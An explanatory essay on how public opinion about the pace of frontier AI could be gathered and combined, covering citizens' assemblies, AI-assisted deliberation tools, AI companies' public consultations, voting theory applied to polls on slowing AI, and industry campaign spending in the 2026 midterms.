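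Stanford's method could test this. Before and after the weekend, organisers could ask how many months companies should wait between one frontier model and the next, what chance of catastrophe participants think the present pace carries, and what chance they would accept. If participants wanted a shorter wait afterwards, the other two answers would show whether they now thought the risk was smaller or were willing to accept more of it.

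### Software that listens to thousands

The Snohomish assembly took more than 1,000 hours of its members' time, and its organisers could hear each member speak, which would be impossible with a million people. Polls reach large numbers of people by limiting them to a few fixed answers. AI software can now read what people write in their own words, which offers a way around this limit.

Polis, an online platform launched in 2014, is the oldest of the widely used tools. Taiwan used it, with Tang's involvement, to work out rules for Uber. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements written by other participants, and can add their own. The software then groups people who voted similarly, without needing information about their party or job.

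Polis then searches for statements that every group likes. Roughly speaking, it estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. If 95 per cent of one group and 35 per cent of the other agree with a statement, it has 65 per cent support overall but scores only 0.95 × 0.35 = 0.33. If 62 per cent and 58 per cent agree with another statement, it has less support overall (60 per cent) but ranks higher, with a score of 0.62 × 0.58 = 0.36.

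Ranking statements by their support across every group rewards people for writing things their opponents can accept, which is useful in an angry debate but would be less useful for setting the pace of AI. "Companies should be honest about the risks" would probably score well in every group, while "companies should train new models more slowly" might rank near the bottom because one group rejected it, even if most people agreed. Officials who read only the consensus list could conclude that the public had no view on speed.

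Most participants also vote on only a few of the statements, which leaves the table full of gaps. Remesh, a commercial platform that the United Nations has used in peace talks, fills these gaps by predicting how each person would have voted. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) gives the reported accuracy of these predictions as 75 to 80 per cent.

### The Habermas Machine and generative social choice

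Polis can only choose among statements that somebody has written. A language model can write new ones. In 2024 Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which drafts a statement that a divided group might accept. It works as follows:

1. Each member of the group privately writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts a set of possible group statements.
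3. Another model, which has learned each member's tastes from how they ranked statements on a different topic, predicts how they would rank the drafts. A voting rule combines the predictions to find the top four.
4. The members rank these four themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
5. Everyone writes a criticism of the winner, and the process runs again with the criticisms included.

In tests with several thousand people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided at the end than at the start. This lead is small, but software can serve many groups at once. The groups had about five members each, and Revel and Pénigaud point out that fitting a separate model to every participant becomes impractical as the numbers grow. A consultation of 100,000 people would therefore need either 20,000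 small groups, with some way of merging their statements, or a simpler method.

A single statement is the wrong format for a divided public. Fish and colleagues designed generative social choice (2023) to produce a short list instead. If *n* people share a list of *k* statements, any group of *n*/*k* people who agree with one another is large enough to deserve its own statement. With 100 people and five statements, any 20 who agree would deserve one.

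The algorithm builds the list one statement at a time. A language model writes a statement intended to please 20 people as much as possible, and another model predicts how much each person would like it. The algorithm counts the 20 predicted to like it most as represented, sets them aside and repeats the process with the remaining 80. Suppose 60 of the 100 people want slower AI, 20 want it faster and 20 want different speeds for different uses. Picking the five most popular statements could produce five that all call for slower AI. Fish and colleagues' rule requires the list to include a statement that represents each of the two smaller groups.

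They proved that the method has this property if the language models do their part accurately. When they tried it on a question about personalised chatbots, 93 of 100 participants said that the list of five statements represented them mostly or perfectly. But Revel and Pénigaud note that participants liked statements that a language model had written from a plain request, without the algorithm, about as much. The more elaborate method has the advantage of guaranteeing a minority its share, which matters most when the minority is unpopular.

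Software can also help people talk to each other, as well as summarise their views. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, reports a randomised experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Some first talked with a chatbot that asked about their reasoning without steering it. Their group discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a standard index of quality than discussions without any preparation, so the average prepared group did better than about 62 per cent of the unprepared ones. Thinking alone beforehand helped much less. The benefit was largest in groups whose members disagreed, so the method might suit an assembly on the pace of AI.

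The cheapest option is to survey AI models that imitate people instead of surveying the people themselves. In 2024 Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model predicted participants' survey answers about 85 per cent as accurately as the participants repeated their own answers two weeks later, but this method still requires long interviews. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, tested simulated respondents for the Pew Research Center and found that they estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. If a government used such simulations to decide the pace of AI, it would misjudge some groups much more than others, and people in those groups would have had no chance to correct the errors.

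### What AI companies have asked the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. The participants used Polis to contribute 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into principles and trained a small model on them. About half of these principles overlapped with the ones Anthropic already used. The model was as capable as one trained on the company's own constitution and showed less social bias in tests.

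Anthropic did not adopt the public's constitution for its products, but in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for the rights of disabled people, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. The public's influence was very small, and Anthropic alone decided how large it would be.

OpenAI announced its Democratic Inputs grants in the same year. Ten teams received $100,000 each to test ways of consulting the public about how AI should behave, and Fish and colleagues' work was among the projects it funded. OpenAI said from the start that it did not intend the results to be binding, at least for now. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to judge chatbot answers and compared their judgements with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The judgements mostly matched the Model Spec. Where they differed, OpenAI changed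 some passages and left others unchanged.

In Anthropic's later and largest consultation, an AI interviewer asked roughly 81,000 Claude users what they hoped for from AI and what worried them. A human team would have needed years to read that many interviews, so the consultation shows that the quickest tier of Landemore's plan is technically feasible. But it reached only people who already used Claude, and Anthropic did not commit to acting on the answers.

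The companies in Stanford's 2025 forum say they value what they heard. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the participants' wishes on consent, openness and cultural differences, but it names no product decision that the forum changed.

All these consultations asked how AI should behave or what people want from it. None asked the public when the company should train its next model. A company risks little by asking how its chatbot should behave, and the answers may improve the product. It has good reason not to ask about pace, because the public might tell it to slow down, and doing so could lose it its competitive position.

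### Who says yes to the invitation

Most people invited to deliberate decline. Revel and Pénigaud put the usual acceptance rate for citizens' assemblies at 8 to 13 per cent. In Meta's 2023 forum, 9.4 per cent of the people YouGov interviewed took part.

Balancing an assembly by age and gender does not ensure that its opinions are representative if those opinions affect who accepts an invitation. Suppose 60 per cent of a county's residents are worried about AI, and that 12 per cent of the worried accept an invitation but only 6 per cent of the others do. Three-quarters of the volunteers will then be worried, so an assembly drawn from them can match the county's age distribution and still over-represent worried residents.

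Meta's forum may have had the opposite bias, although Chang and colleagues call its participants "highly representative" and weight the sample by age, gender and education. Nearly 60 per cent of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot before the event, while Pew found in early 2024 that only 23 per cent of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. Pew asked only about ChatGPT, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. It seems that most people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots already use them.

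Organisers can reduce the bias by asking volunteers for their views before the lottery and using the answers to select a balanced group. Britain's 2020 climate assembly did this and reserved seats for people who were not very concerned about climate change. An assembly on AI could balance its members by their answers to the polling question on pace, because good national figures exist for it. It would still miss people who don't volunteer because they distrust such exercises.

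### Whether 29 people are enough

A random sample of 29 has a margin of error of about 18 points, which is too large for a useful poll. The 80 per cent threshold makes up for much of that. Suppose only half the county would support a recommendation after going through the same three weekends. The chance that at least 24 of 29 randomly chosen residents would vote for it is about 1 in 3,700. Members influence each other over three weekends of talking, so the real protection is weaker, but a high threshold makes it unlikely that a small group will pass something most residents would reject.

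The drawback is that the assembly will also block things most residents want. A recommendation that three-quarters of the county would support has about a 23 per cent chance of passing. None of the five national polls that Hendrix compiled found 80 per cent support for a slower pace, so an assembly that mirrored the polls and voted by the Snohomish rules would probably make no recommendation on pace, and the present pace would continue. Some of the organisers' most important decisions are therefore about what happens when members cannot agree.

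### Who frames the evidence

Organisers choose the question, speakers and timetable for a citizens' assembly. Revel and Pénigaud consider this dependence on organisers the major weakness of assemblies, which have rarely managed to change the terms of the question they were given. Snohomish County's assembly provides several examples. Facilitators limited the time for discussing the environmental effects of data centres. The county executive kept its own staff away, saying this was to protect the assembly's independence. One speaker runs Civic Marketplace, a company with an interest in what governments buy. The company later supported Barrett and Greene's admiring article about the assembly.

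The sponsors of other exercises also have interests. Meta chose the four countries for its 2023 forum. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) describes a Swiss assembly of 40 members that made 20 proposals and was organised by a university's AI centre. Such sponsors may behave impeccably, but their interests give anyone who dislikes the result an easy reason to dismiss it.

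Some simple rules can limit organisers' influence over an assembly. Members can have the right to call their own witnesses and change the agenda by a vote, and supporters and opponents of slower AI can each choose half the speakers. A more expensive check is to hold two assemblies on the same question with different organisers. If both recommend a year between frontier models, the framing probably did not produce the answer. If one recommends a year and the other no delay, officials will know not to rely on either.

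Revel and Pénigaud think AI-run consultation may suffer less from this problem, since people can write whatever they like and no committee stands between them and the result. This is too hopeful, because somebody still picks the model and writes its instructions. A model told to "find common ground" will produce a different summary from one told to "list the disagreements". This influence is also harder to see than in an assembly, where members can notice a facilitator changing the subject.

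### What a summary leaves out

Language models tend to leave out differences between people's views when they summarise them. Ten people may want slower AI because they fear for their jobs, ten because they fear extinction, and ten because they think that building a mind is an insult to God. A summary could accurately report that all 30 favour a slower pace, but a law protecting jobs would satisfy only the first ten, and a safety certificate only the second ten. Religious and other minority reasons are the most likely to be left out, because they are rarer in the models' training data and harder to restate in neutral language.

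Generative social choice reduces the loss by giving each large enough group its own statement, but groups smaller than *n*/*k* have no such guarantee. Organisers can also show every participant the summary, ask whether it includes their view, and publish the share who say no in each part of the population. Revel and Pénigaud suggest testing the software beforehand with made-up opinions. For instance, researchers could give it 70 statements in favour of slowing down and 30 against, and check over many runs whether the summaries give the minority's arguments fair weight or omit them.

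### Compass or command

In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) make the most ambitious case for these tools. They imagine a table of everyone's considered preferences, with a row for each person and a column for each possible future. They call its contents the "will of humanity", and they want governments, companies and the most powerful AI systems to act on it. Nobody could ask every person about every future, so software would have to estimate most of the table. They argue that if humanity is to choose its own future, its most powerful systems must aim at what people want, since any other target would take that choice away. They leave open how to combine the rows into one decision. Konya works for Remesh, which sells software of this kind.

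Revel and Pénigaud accept such tools for discovering what people think but reject them for making binding decisions. They deny that a collective will exists before someone measures it. What people seem to want depends on the questions and on the method of combining the answers, so any tool's output is one reasonable picture among several. They compare it to a compass, which helps a traveller without prescribing the route.

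They add three arguments against letting AI-made summaries bind anyone. First, people can only consent to rules they understand, and although anyone can check that each ballot counts once, they can't check that a language model gave 100,000 essays equal weight. Second, a model can't be held accountable. A minister who misreads the public can lose office, while a model faces no such penalty and can generate a plausible justification for whatever it produced. Third, they fear that people would stop questioning a system they believed to be wiser than themselves.

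These arguments are strong against a government that would set the pace of AI directly from a model's summary, but much weaker if people vote at the end. In the Habermas Machine, members rank the final drafts, and organisers could also put the winning draft to a ballot. The software would then draft proposals, and the votes would be as easy to check as in any election. The software would still have some influence, because people cannot vote for a proposal that never reaches the ballot. Participants would need a way to force a proposal onto the ballot, for example by collecting a fixed number of signatures.

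The arguments about opaque software do not apply to an assembly like the one in Snohomish County, where people wrote the recommendations and anyone could check a count of 24. A binding vote by an assembly has a different problem, because everyone outside the assembly would have to obey a decision they had no vote on.

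## Combining many preferred speeds into one

Any ballot on the pace of AI, whether held by a whole country or by 29 people in a county hall, needs a rule for combining the votes. Konya and colleagues left the choice of rule open. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine preferences, offers a good rule if everyone's preferred speeds lie along one line. If they don't, reasonable rules can produce different results from the same votes.

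### Why the middle speed wins

Five voters have ideal speeds of 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100, where 0 is a complete stop to the growth of AI capabilities and 100 is the present pace. Suppose their preferences are single-peaked, which means that each voter likes a speed less the further it is above or below their ideal. The median ideal speed is 50, with two voters below it and two above.

In a vote between 50 and 80, the voters at 0, 20 and 50 choose 50, which wins by three to two. In a vote between 50 and 20, the voters at 50, 80 and 100 choose 50, and it wins again. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median always wins such votes. The median voter prefers the median to any faster speed, and so does everyone with a slower ideal, because the faster speed is further from what they want. If the number of voters is odd, these people are a majority. The same argument works in reverse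 for any speed slower than the median.

An option that would beat every other option in a head-to-head vote is called a Condorcet winner. If a government chose a speed other than the median, a majority would prefer the median.

### What people gain by exaggerating

The average of the five ideal speeds is also 50, but a voter can shift it by misreporting her ideal speed. If the voter at 80 reports 100, the average rises to 54, which is closer to what she wants, while the median stays at 50. If the voter at 20 expects this, he has a reason to report 0, so the average would soon reflect how far people were willing to exaggerate.

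Exaggerated answers distort the average more when the scale has no upper limit. Suppose 1,000 people say how many months companies should wait between one frontier model and the next. If 999 write 6 and one writes 60,000, the average is 66 months, but the median is still 6.

The median rule is strategy-proof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting a preference. The voter at 80 would like a result above 50, but any report of 50 or more leaves the median unchanged, and a report below 50 can only lower it, away from her ideal. The voter at 50 already has what she wants. The economist Hervé Moulin proved the general result in 1980, and *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) applies it to people who rate a chatbot's answers. If one rater thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6, the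 first rater can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0, but the median remains 6.

Voters also have nothing to gain by lying under other percentiles, for the same reason as before. Suppose a law allows a slowdown only as far as 80 per cent of voters support. Four of the five voters have an ideal of 80 or slower, but only three have an ideal of 50 or slower, so the pace would be 80. A high threshold for slowing down therefore moves the decision from the middle voter to someone who prefers a pace closer to the present one.

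The median can swing sharply when opinion is split between extremes. If 510 people out of 1,000 want the present pace (100) and 490 want a complete stop (0), the median is 100. If 20 of the 510 then switch to wanting a stop, the median falls to 0, while the average moves only from 51 to 49. American opinion isn't split like that now, since "slow down" was the most common answer in both September polls that offered it. But the gap between the parties widened sharply this autumn, and if it keeps widening, laboratories could face opposite orders after successive votes. Limiting how far the pace may change between votes would reduce these swings.

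### The September polls under different rules

Two of the September polls were worded differently but offered the same four choices: stop, slow down, keep the current pace or go faster. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 per cent chose to stop, 47 per cent to slow down, 14 per cent to keep the current pace and 5 per cent to go faster, while 4 per cent gave no answer. In the CBS News poll, the shares were 12, 43, 37 and 7 per cent, in the same order.

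The median answer is the one given by the middle respondent when respondents are ordered from the slowest preferred speed to the fastest. In both polls, that answer is "slow down".

| Rule | Quinnipiac | CBS |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | Slow down (47%) | Slow down (43%) |
| Median answer | Slow down | Slow down |
| Slower pace needs more than 50% | Passes (77%) | Passes (55%) |
| Slower pace needs 60% | Passes | Fails |
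| Slower pace needs 80%, as in Snohomish County | Fails, or just passes without the people who gave no answer | Fails |
| Present pace or faster needs 60% to continue | Fails (19%) | Fails (44%) |

If slowing down requires 60 per cent support, the two polls give different results. In the CBS poll, most people want AI companies to slow down or stop, but the majority falls short of 60 per cent, so the present pace continues. The last row reverses the burden of proof, so that companies need 60 per cent support to continue at the present pace, which they don't get in either poll. With the CBS figures, the default therefore decides the outcome. People who think a mistaken slowdown is easy to undo and a catastrophe impossible to undo have a reason to put the burden on the companies, while those who expect a slowdown to give China a permanent lead have a reason to put it on supporters of a slowdown.

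The result in the 80 per cent row only just passes the threshold. Among people who gave Quinnipiac an answer, the share for slowing or stopping is 77 out of 96, or 80.2 per cent, but the published figures are rounded, so the unrounded share could be below 80 per cent.

An average requires assigning a number to each answer. If stopping counts as 0, slowing down as 50, the current pace as 100 and going faster as 150, the average is 47 in the Quinnipiac poll and 70 in the CBS poll. If slowing down counts as 80, the averages become 62 and 83. The median needs only the order of the answers, which is an advantage when nobody knows what respondents meant by "slow down". For the same reason, a regulator cannot use it to determine how much slower the pace should be.

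Picking the most common answer, which most newspapers do by default, is the least reliable of these rules. If CBS had not offered "speed up" and everyone who chose it had chosen the current pace instead, the current pace would have had 44 per cent and slowing down 43. That difference is far smaller than the poll's margin of error, but it means the leading answer could depend on whether the pollster offered an option that hardly anyone wanted.

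Splitting an answer has a larger effect. If CBS had offered "slow down a little" and "slow down a lot", and the 43 per cent had divided evenly between them, the current pace would have come first with 37 per cent. Social choice theorists call such near-duplicates clones. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 52 per cent of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Listing the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options splits its supporters 26 to 26, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48 per cent. Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power raised the same difficulty by offering three options.

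### When half-measures are the worst option

Black's argument depends on single-peaked preferences, but one respectable view about AI breaks this condition. A person may want full speed because she thinks the first country to build very powerful AI will gain a lasting advantage. If her country won't race, she would rather everyone stopped. She thinks slowing down would lose the race and still leave the danger in place, so she prefers either full speed or a complete stop to anything in between.

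Suppose the public divides into three equal groups:

- The first ranks stop above slow, and slow above full speed.
- The second ranks slow above full speed, and full speed above stop.
- The third ranks full speed above stop, and stop above slow.

The first and third groups prefer stop to slow, the first and second prefer slow to full speed, and the second and third prefer full speed to stop. Majority preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each individual's preferences are consistent. Whichever option the government chooses, two-thirds of the public would prefer the same alternative. If it holds a vote between two options and then a vote between the winner and the third, the option it saved until last will win.

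The median rule also stops being strategy-proof. In the earlier example of five voters at 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100, suppose the voter at 100 hates half-measures so much that she prefers 20 to 50. If she reports 0 instead of 100, she moves the median from 50 to 20.

Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters that shows how much then depends on the rule. Their options are simply A, B and C. With the three speeds in their place, the rankings look like this:

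| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Stop | Slow | Full speed |
| 4 | Stop | Full speed | Slow |
| 9 | Slow | Full speed | Stop |
| 4 | Full speed | Stop | Slow |
| 2 | Full speed | Slow | Stop |

Here too the majorities run in a circle. Stop beats slow by 12 to 11, slow beats full speed by 13 to 10, and full speed beats stop by 15 to 8. Three well-known rules break the circle in three different ways:

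1. The Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. Full speed wins with 25 points, against 24 for slow and 20 for stop.
2. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places and passes its ballots on to those voters' next choices. Full speed has only six first places and goes out. Four of its ballots pass to stop and two to slow, and stop wins by 12 to 11.
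3. Ranked pairs keeps the large majorities and discards the smallest one that completes the circle. That is the one-vote majority for stop over slow. What remains puts slow above full speed and full speed above stop, so slow wins.

Revel and Pénigaud deny that a collective will exists before someone measures it, and these 23 voters illustrate their point well. But the three rules disagree only because eight of the voters put slow last. If those eight had put it second, all three would have chosen slow. The claim that the result is only a product of the method is therefore too strong when preferences are single-peaked, because then there is one speed that a majority prefers to each of the others.

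Some voting rules don't find that speed. Suppose 40 people out of 100 want to stop, 25 want to slow down and 35 want to go at full speed, and the first and last groups both have slowing down as their second choice. In head-to-head votes, slowing down would beat stopping by 60 to 40 and full speed by 65 to 35. Instant runoff would still eliminate it first because it has the fewest first-choice votes.

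None of the five national pollsters asked for second choices, so their polls can't show whether preferences on the pace of AI form a circle, but the figures limit the possibilities. Stopping could beat slowing down only if most people who like the present pace, or want a faster one, would rather stop than slow down. The share would have to be more than 85 per cent in the CBS poll and about 95 per cent in the Quinnipiac poll. That seems very unlikely, so "slow down" probably beats "stop" in both. Its lead over the present pace in the CBS poll is less secure. It would disappear if more than about half of those who chose "stop" saw slowing down as a useless half-measure and preferred to keep the present pace. A pollster could find out by also asking, "And if that were not possible, which would you prefer?"

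### Two impossibility theorems

Since each of these rules has a flaw, it is natural to look for a better one. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that any rule based on rankings must give something up. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule turns every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking. The collective ranking must be complete, so that it compares every pair of options, and transitive, so that it never runs in a circle. Arrow asked for two further conditions:

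- Unanimity: if every voter ranks X above Y, the collective ranking does too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of X and Y depends only on how each voter orders X and Y, and not on where anyone puts a third option.

Arrow's theorem states that the only rules that meet all these requirements are dictatorships, in which the group prefers X to Y whenever one particular voter does, whatever the others want.

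The theorem does not show that democracy is impossible or that all rules are equally bad. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the usual lesson is to relax the independence condition and accept that a third option may sometimes affect the order of the other two. The theorem does not apply to a referendum with two options, where majority rule meets every condition. Nor does it apply if everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line and the number of voters is odd, because majority votes then produce a consistent ranking. It covers only rules that use rankings, not those that use scores or prices.

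The second theorem, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, is about whether voters can gain by ranking options dishonestly. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved it in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in 1975. It applies to any rule that picks a single winner from voters' rankings, accepts every possible ranking, leaves nothing to chance, and allows at least three different options to win. Under any such rule, either the same voter's favourite always wins, or a voter can sometimes get a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking.

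Among the 23 voters, full speed beats slow by one point under the Borda count. If two of the nine people who favour slow falsely rank full speed last, full speed loses two points and slow wins by 24 to 23. This example takes two liars, but the theorem guarantees that under any such rule one is sometimes enough.

With only two options, nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. When preferences are single-peaked, the median rule also gives voters no reason to misstate their preferred speed. Scoring the options doesn't remove the incentive to vote strategically, because Gibbard's version of the theorem covers any kind of ballot, including ratings out of ten.

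The practical question for the pace of AI is therefore whether the choice can be limited to two options or to positions along one line. A referendum with two options gives great power to whoever writes the ballot paper, even though it looks safest. If the public consisted of the three equal groups, that person could get any result by choosing which pair to offer. A vote on one number, such as the months between frontier models, leaves the ballot writer less room to influence the result, and it would also put a figure on "slow down".

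### Paying for votes with credits

The median gives a person who slightly prefers a slower pace the same influence as one who strongly prefers it. Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl and others developed, is designed to record the difference. Each voter receives a limited number of credits to divide among several questions. One vote on a question takes 1 credit, two take 4, three take 9, and *n* votes take *n*² credits.

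Because the cost in credits is the square of the number of votes, each vote costs more than the last. The first costs 1 credit, the second 3, the third 5, and the *n*th 2*n* − 1. A voter who thinks each vote on AI is worth 10 credits will cast five, since a sixth would cost 11. A voter who cares twice as much, and thinks each vote is worth 20, will cast ten, twice as many.

A committed minority can therefore beat a lukewarm majority. Suppose four people each spend 4 credits on slowing AI down, while a fifth spends their whole budget of 100 credits on keeping the present pace. The four cast two votes each, for a total of eight, and the fifth casts ten, so the present pace wins. If two more people joined the four, slowing down would win by 12 to 10.

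Whether that is an improvement depends on why people care. A patient waiting for a new drug and an AI company employee with a large shareholding both have a strong interest in speed, and quadratic voting would count them in the same way. It would also do nothing useful in a vote on pace alone, because everyone would spend all 100 credits on the one question and the result would be the same as giving each person one vote. Organisers would have to put other questions on the same ballot, such as AI in schools or the siting of data centres, and their choice would affect how many credits people had left for pace.

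The rule also rewards people who vote under false names. Someone with 100 credits can buy ten votes on one question. If she poses as four people and divides the credits equally among them, each can buy five votes, for a total of 20. With 100 false names, she gets 100 votes from the same 100 credits. In practice, she would probably receive a separate budget for each false name, which would make the problem worse.

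Collusion works in a similar way. Suppose one voter cares only about the pace of AI and another only about schools. Acting alone, each buys ten votes on one question. If they agree to help each other, each can buy seven votes on each question for 98 credits, and each cause gets 14 votes. This requires no false names, and in a secret ballot nobody could detect the bargain, though neither voter could be sure that the other had kept it.

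Conitzer and colleagues call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can benefit from taking part under several accounts. They point out that this matters a good deal online but hardly at all when people raise their hands in a room. The median rule is not false-name-proof either. If the voter at 100 adds two false ballots at 100, the median of the seven moves from 50 to 80. But she needs a whole extra ballot for each step, and the organisers can prevent that by checking identities, as in any election. Quadratic voting needs the same checks and also some protection against bargains between real people.

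### Fast for medicine, slow for weapons

Tang wants different speeds for different kinds of AI, and many voters probably do too. Pace then has several dimensions, so a middle speed is no longer guaranteed to beat all others, even if each voter has a single favourite and likes other outcomes less the further they are from it.

Suppose three voters must set one speed for AI in medicine and another for AI in weapons, each from 0 to 100. Dina wants AI to move at full speed in medicine and not at all in weapons, so her ideal is (100, 0). Emil wants neither (0, 0), and Farah wants both at full speed (100, 100). Each voter judges a pair of speeds by its straight-line distance from their ideal, as on a map. The last three columns give these distances, so a lower number is better.

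| Package | Medicine | Weapons | Dina | Emil | Farah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Y | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 112 |
| Z | 50 | 50 | 71 | 71 | 71 |

Dina and Farah prefer X to Y, Dina and Emil prefer Y to Z, and Emil and Farah prefer Z to X, so the majorities run in a circle again. Nobody in this example thinks half-measures are the worst option. The circle appears because the voters can form a different alliance for each pair of packages.

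Richard McKelvey in 1976 and Norman Schofield in 1978 proved that when policies have two or more dimensions, there is usually no policy that beats all the others in a majority vote. A chair who controls the agenda can then, in principle, lead voters from any policy to any other through a series of majority votes, provided that they vote honestly each time. Real legislatures are more stable than the theorem might suggest, partly because their rules limit who may propose what and when.

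One such rule is to vote on each speed separately. The median for medicine is 100 and the median for weapons is 0, which gives package X. If nobody's view of one speed depends on the other, each vote has a stable winner and nobody gains by lying. But Emil and Farah would both prefer Z, a compromise they never get to vote on because the votes are separate.

Separate votes work less well if a voter's preferred speed in one area depends on the speed chosen in the other. A voter may welcome rapid progress in biology only if there are strict limits on weapons, because a model that can design a drug may also help to design a pathogen. She can't decide how to vote on biology until she knows the result of the vote on weapons. The organisers could hold the votes in sequence, but the order might then affect the outcome.

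A laboratory cannot train a general-purpose model quickly for medicine and slowly for weapons, but it can offer the model to hospitals and refuse it to armies. A workable ballot might therefore ask for one speed for developing frontier models and a separate speed for their use in each field. The first question would have a meaningful median answer, and the others would concern choices that regulators can make separately.

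### The voting rule inside chatbots

AI companies already combine the preferences of many people, though usually to decide how a chatbot should answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, people pick the better of two answers, over many pairs. A reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, and the company trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

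Conitzer and colleagues argued that this amounts to voting under a rule that nobody deliberately chose. They proposed making the choice explicit. A jury would rank several answers, a known voting rule would merge the rankings, and the company would train the model on the result. Alternatively, software could learn to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, then combine the predicted ratings of a group that mirrors the population.

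Two years later, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveyed what researchers had since worked out. With unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough reward model, the standard method ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would. An answer does well if people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative, so the method favours answers that are widely acceptable over those that some people love and others hate. If a company first reduces each comparison to a majority verdict, as many do, the method instead follows Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win.

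Under the Borda count, adding a near-copy of an option, known as a clone, can change which option wins. This could matter for Landemore's plan to have AI models draft a text from millions of chatbot conversations. Suppose 60 people out of 100 want a slower pace and 40 want the present one. With only these two options, the slower pace wins. The drafting model then adds a clumsier version of "keep the present pace", which everyone ranks just below the original. The 60 each give two points to the slower pace and one to the original wording, while the 40 each give two to the original and one to the copy. The present pace now wins by 140 points to 120, though nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues note that language models routinely produce near-duplicates, which, unlike exact copies, are not easy to merge. An organiser could avoid the problem by holding the final vote under a rule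 whose result clones do not affect, such as ranked pairs.

The same survey points out that the usual training method treats disagreement as noise, as if everyone were trying to report one correct answer and some had made mistakes. The answer "too fast" depends on both *r*, the risk that the current pace carries, and *t*, the risk that a person would accept. The assumption fits estimates of *r* reasonably well but fits *t* poorly. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether AI developers should ever count some people's feedback more than others'. For the pace of AI, the case for unequal weights is much stronger for *r* than for *t*, because some people have a better record of judging such risks.

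They suggest in their conclusion that social choice could also help decide which AI systems people build in the first place. One of their remedies for disagreement is to give each group its own option. Diners who can't agree on a restaurant can go to two, and a company could train different chatbots for groups with different values. Generative social choice similarly gives each large group its own statement instead of picking a single winner. But this remedy doesn't work for deciding which systems to build. Two groups who want different speeds for frontier AI can't each have their own, because the people who voted to slow down would still live with the effects of the models that the others went on building.

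## How the signal can be manipulated

The median rule gives voters no reason to misreport the speed they want, but it can't correct for manipulation that happens before the answers are combined. Someone could word the question to favor one answer, spend months trying to change voters' opinions, or submit answers under invented names. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts the value of OpenAI and of Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. With that much at stake, a binding vote on the pace of AI would attract manipulation at every stage, and much of it would be legal.

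### Who chooses the question

Quinnipiac and CBS polls in September got results 22 points apart, probably largely because of wording, though neither pollster was trying to steer the answer. Someone who wanted a particular result could test ten wordings on small samples and use the most favorable one in a national poll. They could also avoid asking about the subject, as AI companies have done in their own consultations.

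A company that runs its own consultation controls the process meant to check its conduct. It decides when to ask, which users see the question, which model summarises the answers and whether outsiders can read them. Landemore's plan begins on the companies' own platforms. She has first-hand knowledge of this arrangement, having advised OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme in 2023. She wants to use the companies because no government or broadcaster has ever had two-way contact with so many people at once. She also points out that in 2022 Meta ran small online discussions about harassment in its virtual-reality service, involving nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries.

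Landemore concedes that if a single model drafted the text, the only record of how it did so would come from the company that built it. She suggests using models from several companies, so that outsiders can check where they disagree. That might expose one company's slant on privacy or religion. It would help less with the pace of AI, because a limit would bind all the companies and they may share an interest in avoiding it. The bias would not always favour speed, since a company with the best model might welcome a rule that stopped its rivals from catching up.

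### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Most of the AI industry's election spending went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they act independently of candidates. Leading the Future, one of two competing networks, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It has received $125 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, and from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026).

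Public First, the other network, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's non-profit arm, Public First Action, on the condition that none of it is spent on elections, and that Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. People who build frontier AI are therefore funding both sides of the debate over regulating it.

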